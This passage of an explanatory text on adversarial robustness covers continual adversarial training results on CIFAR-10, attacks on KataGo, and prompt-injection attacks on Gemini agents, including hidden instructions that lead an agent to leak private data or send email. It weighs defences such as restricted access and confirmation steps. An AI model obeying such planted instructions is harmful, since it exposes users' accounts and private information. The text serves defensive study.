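Here h(x) is the network's list of raw class scores for a clean picture, before the network converts them into probabilities, and C(x) is the set of altered versions the attack allows. The penalty is a weight λ times the furthest the attack can move the scores. For example, if a picture scores 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and the attack changes these to 2 and 2, the scores have moved by √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2. With λ = 0.5, this adds about 1.1 to the loss. The penalty resembles the second term in TRADES but measures the distance between scores instead of comparing probabilities.

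Dai and colleagues justify it with a bound. For two attacks,

difference in loss ≤ M · (d₁ + d₂) + a sampling error,

where d₁ and d₂ are the average distances that each attack can move the scores, and M depends on how steeply the loss changes with the scores. If neither attack can move the scores far, a network that resists one must resist the other almost as well. However, training on one attack directly reduces only that attack's distance, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the other distance will stay small.

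They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with four attacks in sequence: ℓ2 noise, slight warping of the picture, ℓ∞ noise and colour changes. The initial training took 100 passes through the data, and each update took 10. The table shows worst-of-several accuracy over the attacks known at each stage. "Sampled" means Croce and Hein's method of drawing one known attack for each batch.

| Latest attack added | Newest attack only | Newest only, with penalty | Sampled | Sampled, with penalty | Max strategy |
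|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 noise | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| Warping | 41.1% | 55.0% | 48.1% | 55.8% | 51.3% |
| ℓ∞ noise | 8.0% | 36.7% | 29.0% | 35.7% | 35.2% |
| Colour change | 2.5% | 19.2% | 29.4% | 34.9% | 36.0% |

Training only on the newest attack quickly undoes the defences against earlier ones. The update for ℓ∞ noise cut accuracy under warping from 54.5% to 11.2% without the penalty, and from 61.5% to 47.3% with it. By the fourth attack, the penalty alone was no longer enough, and the network also needed continued training on the older attacks.

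The penalty helped most before the network was trained on the new attacks. A network trained only on ℓ2 noise classified 2.1% of warped pictures correctly, and adding the penalty raised this to 48.2%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.4%. An operator using the network with the penalty would be much less exposed to warping while preparing an update against it.

The last update with sampling and the penalty took 3.4 hours. Training a new network from scratch on all four attacks with the max strategy took 61 hours and reached 37.4%, only 2.5 points more than the updated network. When Dai and colleagues used the max strategy for updates, it also did slightly better than the penalty, and the whole sequence took about 27 hours either way. But its last update took 8.5 hours, so it was slower to defend against a new attack. On two other datasets, training from scratch did better than updating.

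Dai and colleagues chose the order of the attacks themselves. An attacker who studied each update would look for the system's weakest remaining point, as the attackers did in Go, so accuracy after each update could be lower in practice.

### What a partial repair is worth

Retraining reliably stops people who copy an old attack. It stopped KataGo's original attacker almost completely, and it stopped most of the old attacks on Gemini. This is useful when many attackers lack the skill or equipment to make new attacks, and when the defender can respond quickly.

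Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give spam filtering as an example of a contest with many rounds. Spammers once commonly misspelled suspicious words to get past filters, and researchers built a filter that resisted this trick. The filter was useful even though it could not stop every kind of spam. A filter that lets through a few messages still blocks most spam, whereas a lock that opens for one intruder may have failed completely. The filter's operator can also collect the missed messages and train on them.

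When attackers can make new attacks, the benefit of retraining is that those attacks take more effort. The final defender in the nine-round experiment was clearly harder to beat at high search than the original KataGo. The evidence from Gemini is less clear. An attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to make. TAP needed 2,700 queries to find its best email attack on Gemini 2.0 and 2,160 on Gemini 2.5, so retraining made the attack less successful but didn't increase the number of queries needed to find it. Someone who sent the Gemini 2.5 attack to many users with no other protection would still succeed with about half of them.

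Making one attack harder helps only if the alternatives are just as hard. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign doesn't need stickers computed to fool the classifier, since they could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. At a checkpoint with both a camera and a guard, an intruder would prefer a realistic prosthetic disguise to patterned glasses, because the disguise could fool both.

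The easiest attack may be to submit unmodified inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training can make this easier because it usually lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs. With the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Mądry and colleagues built in 2017, an attacker submitting random unmodified pictures would need about 21 tries on average to find an error after ordinary training, but about 8 after adversarial training.

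Gilmer and colleagues also tested the digit classifier from the same work, which resists faint noise very well. They reduced its accuracy to 0% by altering only the background and leaving the digit readable. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle usually caused an error within about six tries, and this required no knowledge of the network.

Whether the repair is worthwhile depends partly on how common attacks are. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points and raised accuracy under PGD by 42.3 points. If every error is equally harmful, the gain outweighs the loss only when more than about 16% of pictures are attacked. If an error on an attacked picture does ten times as much harm as one on a clean picture, the threshold drops to about 2%. Both thresholds assume that attackers use the attack the network was trained on. If they switch to another, the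 loss in clean accuracy remains and the gain may disappear.

### Checks that don't depend on the model

An operator can often remove the means of attack instead of training the model to resist the attack. A guard who asks everyone to take off hats, glasses and masks stops any attack that relies on them, including hat stickers with new patterns. This doesn't work for make-up in ordinary colours or a prosthetic disguise that the guard can't detect, but the guard can also compare the person with the stored photograph the system matched.

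Wang and colleagues added a rule to KataGo that stopped the passing attack in every game and barely changed KataGo's strength. At 2,048 visits, the version with the rule won 461 of 1,000 games against the version without it. The programmers could define a premature pass exactly, but such a rule is harder to write for rings, which come in many shapes and are usually harmless.

For a language-model agent, the equivalent is to limit what it can do after an attack has fooled it. OpenAI recommends letting its browser agent work without access to the user's accounts when the task doesn't need them. An agent without access to an email account can't send a resignation letter from it, even if a hidden instruction tells it to. OpenAI's agent also asks for confirmation before certain steps, such as buying something or sending an email, but this is a weaker safeguard because it works only if the user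 reads the request carefully. Fortune (2025) also describes Watch Mode, a feature meant to keep users aware of what the agent is doing on sensitive sites.

Safeguards that the model has to interpret are less independent. After the untrusted text, Shi and colleagues added a reminder not to reveal private information. In the calendar test with TAP, attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the reminder, 94.6% against the retrained Gemini 2.5 without it, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with it. Most of the protection came from the reminder, which requires no retraining. But the model still has to obey the reminder, which could interfere when a user wants to share private information with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues warn that it may not work in more complex tasks.

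An independent check is most justified when one successful attack would do serious harm, or when attackers can practise in private on a copy of the model. It is worth the delay to ask a person to uncover their face before a laboratory door unlocks, or to confirm a payment before a bank transfers the money. A photo app that sorts holiday pictures by face doesn't need such a check. Cameras that scan a crowd are harder to protect, because nobody is there to ask people to take off their hats.
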